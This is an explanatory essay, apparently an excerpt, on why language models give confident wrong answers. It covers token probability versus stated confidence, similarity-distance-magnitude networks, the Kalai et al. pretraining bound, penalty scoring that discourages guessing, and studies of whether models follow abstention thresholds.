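Suppose a user asks when a little-known bridge opened, and the model first writes, as part of its reasoning, an invented claim that the engineer died in 1911, a year before the opening. The token probability of "1912" is then 0.99. Over ten attempts the reasoning varies, and only four end in 1912, so agreement is 0.4. When asked for its confidence as a percentage, the model writes "80%". The token probability is high because it is calculated with the invented death date in the context. Low agreement signals the problem here, but agreement would be high for a mistake that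 the model repeats every time. The percentage is more generated text, and its accuracy depends on what the model learned about writing percentages.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a real case in which checking whether repeated answers agree would have helped. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

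### Probability with nowhere else to go

The case for blaming the architecture is that softmax must distribute all the probability among a fixed set of classes, which for a language model are the tokens in its vocabulary. An image classifier can respond safely to an unfamiliar picture by giving every class equal probability, but a language model that drew its next token from equal probabilities would write gibberish. To abstain, it has to write something like "I don't know", and those words compete for probability with every possible answer.

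The probabilities also don't show why they are spread out. A model asked to name any day of the year could reasonably give 365 dates the same probability. It could produce the same probabilities when asked for a stranger's birthday, because the date was missing from its training data. The uncertainty is aleatoric in the first case and epistemic in the second. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) likewise says that language models lack mechanisms for estimating the two separately.

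Abstention seems to be ordinary text. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) examined ten models and collected 17 tokens that begin their abstentions. Sorting replies into answers and abstentions by the first token agreed with human judgements 97.6% of the time on average. Most of the exceptions began like answers but turned into abstentions.

This argument applies only to the output layer. Earlier layers can represent the two birthday prompts differently, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activations help predict whether its statements are true. So even though softmax has no separate output for ignorance, a trained model can give "I don't know" a high probability when asked for the stranger's birthday and a low one when asked to name any day.

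One untested proposal, typed uncertainty, would add such a place. Before writing anything, the system would estimate five quantities:

- randomness in the task itself
- knowledge missing from the model
- information missing from the prompt
- disagreement about values that more facts would not settle
- how far the prompt lies from the training data

The system would then compare these estimates with fixed thresholds to determine whether to answer, abstain, ask for clarification or pass the question on. The thresholds are fixed because a decision rule trained on people's preferences might end up reflecting which responses people like instead of the system's uncertainty.

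For the same reason, the proposal would estimate missing knowledge from internal features that the training loss doesn't affect. It's unclear whether real models have usable features of this kind, or why such features would reflect what the model learned if training doesn't affect them. Adding a separate output for ignorance to an architecture is easy, but that doesn't ensure its value is accurate.

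### Checking outputs against labelled examples

Similarity-distance-magnitude (SDM) networks are a much more developed design. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification*, replaces softmax with a function that also depends on how a new input compares with labelled examples. A small network on top of the language model turns each input into a list of features and computes a logit zᵢ for each class. The probability of class i is then

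(2 + q)^(d × zᵢ) / Σⱼ (2 + q)^(d × zⱼ)

The logits supply the magnitude. Similarity, q, is the number of labelled training examples the method counts, starting from the one with the nearest features, until it reaches one that the model got wrong or that has a different label from the new prediction. Distance, d, is the share of held-out examples that lie farther from their nearest training example than the new input does. The method calculates this share for each class and uses the smallest value, which is close to 1 for inputs near the training examples. Setting q to e − 2 and d to 1 gives ordinary softmax.

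With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, softmax confidence is always 0.88. SDM confidence depends on the neighbours:

| Matching neighbours (q) | d | SDM confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 98 | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| 98 | 0 | 0.50 |

When an input is farther away than any held-out example, d is 0 and every class gets the same probability, whatever the weights are. In feature space, this meets version B. Like other methods that use feature distance, it misses unfamiliar inputs whose features land among those of familiar inputs.

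Schmaltz adds the SDM rule, which uses held-out examples to find a region where accuracy should be at least 95% for every class and rejects every input outside it. He trained one classifier to judge whether film reviews were positive and tested it on social media posts. He trained another to tell true statements from false ones, using statements built from templates, and tested it on statements written by a language model. The table compares the SDM rule with answering whenever softmax confidence is at least 0.95.

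| Test inputs | Softmax: answered | Softmax: right | SDM: answered | SDM: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 87% | 98.9% | 65% | 99.6% |
| Social media posts | 46% | 86.1% | 0% | none answered |
| New statements | 40% | 82.8% | 13% | 100% |

SDM avoided confident errors on the posts by rejecting all of them, although 76.8% of its underlying predictions were correct. It answered only about 32 of the 245 statements, and the ones it answered were all true.

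A test with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, had a more useful result. Schmaltz used MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and four-option questions from its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The SDM layer's only input was seven numbers taken from GPT-4o's output. Each method answered when its confidence was at least 0.95.

| Confidence | MMLU: answered | MMLU: right | MMLU-Pro: answered | MMLU-Pro: right |
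|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 74% | 92.1% | 51% | 87.0% |
| Stated percentage | 35% | 95.3% | 16% | 85.7% |
| SDM | 38% | 95.7% | 22% | 95.8% |

The stated percentage was accurate on MMLU and overconfident on the harder questions, while SDM stayed above 95% on both. Four of its most confident "errors" on the computer science questions were mistakes in the answer key.

A second paper, *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (Schmaltz, 2025), tested two other language models and added a Bayesian last layer to the comparison. SDM answered no more than about 2% of the social media posts. With the larger model, Mixtral, the Bayesian layer answered about 12% and was right on 96% of those, so it met the overall target while answering many more posts. But only 79% of the posts it labelled negative were negative, below the 95% that Schmaltz requires for each label. On the true-or-false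 statements, SDM found no region of Mixtral's held-out data that met the 95% target, so it rejected everything. With a target of 94%, it answered about 19% of the statements and was right on 96% of those.

All these tests had a fixed set of answers, such as true or false, so they don't show how SDM would handle a biography or an open question about a birthday. Schmaltz didn't compare SDM with methods that sample several replies, because of the computation they require. "Familiar" here means close to the labelled examples for one task, of which Schmaltz had about 6,000 for the true-or-false statements, 18,000 for the film reviews and 102,000 for the exam questions. This definition can be used even when a model's training data is undisclosed, but each new task requires its own labelled examples.

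Schmaltz also built the idea into a language model's fine-tuning. When generating text, the resulting SDM network still chooses each token as softmax would, and the SDM layer checks the finished output. The system can therefore withhold some unreliable text, but the model can still write it. A follow-up, *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* (2025), reports early evidence that a different training format lets more outputs pass the check. It advises against using that format without the check, because the model's own written verdict would then be about as trustworthy as softmax.

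### Why pretraining produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues attribute confident errors to how language models are trained and evaluated. Pretraining, the first stage of training, fits a model to the distribution of a large body of text. They show that this leads to errors even if every statement in the text is true.

Their proof turns the language model into a classifier. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. The classifier calls a statement valid if the language model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

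share of errors the model generates ≥ 2 × (share it misclassifies) − |V|/|E| − δ

A model that can't tell true statements from false ones must therefore generate false ones, unless δ is large. Here δ measures miscalibration in a narrower sense than elsewhere, by comparing how much total probability the model and the training distribution give to the statements above the threshold. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if the two totals differed, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower the training loss.

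Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that is missing from its training data. The number of birthdays that appear exactly once gives an estimate of how many are missing, because many single appearances suggest that many others never appeared. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts some small terms and comes to 18.0% with 100 million training examples, 364 wrong dates per person and δ = 0.

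This bound holds for any architecture. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) presents an earlier version of the result and says it has nothing to do with data quality or with the transformer, the standard design for language models. Architecture does matter for other errors. A model that uses only the previous two words can't determine whether "out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", so its error rate is at least 50% on a balanced pair of these sentences. A model that uses the whole sentence can avoid these errors, but no architecture can supply a birthday that was never in the data.

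The bound also doesn't make errors inevitable in a finished system. Kalai and colleagues describe a system with a database of answers and a calculator that otherwise replies "I don't know". It never makes an error, but its δ is large because it no longer matches the distribution of ordinary text. *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary from OpenAI, where three of the four researchers worked, concludes that such falsehoods aren't inevitable because models can abstain. Like the lookup table for images, the database system shows that this is possible, but only for a narrow range of inputs.

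### Scoring that rewards guessing

Later training, called post-training, could teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 25% chance of being right therefore scores 0.25 points on average, while abstaining scores zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score this way, and the tenth gives only partial credit for uncertainty.

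They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake). An answer with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so it is worth giving, while the 25% guess averages −2.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer the same 60 questions out of 100. The first abstains on the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right.

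| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 1 (t = 0.5) | 60 | 40 |
| 3 (t = 0.75) | 60 | −20 |

Under the usual scoring, the model with 30 wrong answers ranks first. Changing the penalty removes the incentive to guess. But a model can benefit from the new rule only if it can estimate its chance of being right and act on the estimate.

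### Do models follow the threshold?

Kalai and colleagues published a later version of their work in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports that the four leading models in that paper's case study abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than a model that always abstained.

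Moon then tested 12 versions of four small open models on factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, with a 3-point penalty for errors, their average scores ranged from −1.08 to −0.23 per question, while always abstaining would have scored 0. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points when the threshold was raised from 0.5 to 0.9, although a higher threshold should have made the models abstain more.

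Poor self-knowledge was only part of the reason the models didn't follow the confidence threshold. In another test, Moon told them the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. If the probability is 70%, for example, a model should give the answer at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

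A program outside the model can instead compare the model's chance of being right with the threshold. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct and used labelled questions to convert the probability of "yes" into a chance of being right. The program gave the answer only when that chance exceeded the threshold. Raising the threshold can therefore never increase coverage, whatever the model has learned, but the design doesn't guarantee that the estimated chance is accurate. When Moon fitted the conversion on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, the system scored worse at a threshold of 0.75 than the simple "I abstain" instruction.

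Training models to abstain has had mixed results. Moon trained the language model OLMo 3 7B to decide correctly whether to answer at two thresholds, but it didn't consistently follow other thresholds, and it stopped abstaining when he added one line to the prompt. Training at four thresholds made it answer less often as the threshold rose, but it still failed a test he had set in advance, mainly because its decisions often differed from the rule it had been trained on. Moon cites an earlier study in which reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, left decisions insensitive to the stated threshold. In another study he cites, models each trained for a single penalty did better than an external threshold when penalties were high. Rewarding abstention can also lead a model to abstain on everything.

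Other training rewards accurate percentages, for example by using a proper scoring rule such as the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.57 for stating 0.9 and 0.21 for stating 0.3. Moon cites studies in which fine-tuning taught models to state calibrated confidence. But the reward applies only to questions used in training, so the accuracy of the percentages on other kinds of questions depends on how well the training generalizes.

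*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) summarises large evaluations in which modern models remained poor at abstaining on many kinds of unanswerable questions. It adds that models trained to abstain in one domain often don't do so in another, and that further fine-tuning can weaken the ability. AbstentionBench, a benchmark of unanswerable questions, measures a different skill from Moon's test, because a model may learn to recognise questions that have no answer and still guess when asked for a birthday it doesn't know.

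### When evidence disappears

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence falls when it gets less evidence. Ortiz gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that accepts images, 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model first saw up to 18 frames from each video, and then only 6.

Average stated confidence fell from 0.832 to 0.804. The average token probability of the chosen answer, which Ortiz measured with a separate prompt, rose from 0.870 to 0.876. He concludes that the model's confidence doesn't track how much evidence it has.

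The comparison between 18 and 6 frames supports this conclusion only weakly, because accuracy hardly fell either. Without a confidence threshold, the error rate rose from 23.6% with 18 frames to 27.4% with six. When the system answered only at a stated confidence of at least 0.71, the error rate was 9.4% with 18 frames and 9.3% with six, while coverage dropped from 63.7% to 53.7%. The system therefore kept its error rate steady by answering fewer questions, as it should. In Ortiz's main example, about how one dog holds another down, the model answered correctly with a confidence of 1.00 and then wrongly with a confidence of 0.70, which is just below the threshold, so the system would have abstained the second time.

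Removing half of each video gives stronger evidence for his view. With only the first half, accuracy on the token-probability prompt fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but average token probability barely changed, from 0.871 to 0.861. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 4.7 to 8.8 points. With only the second half, it was 8.5 points. A five-point drop is only about 15 questions out of 300, so the size of the effect is uncertain.
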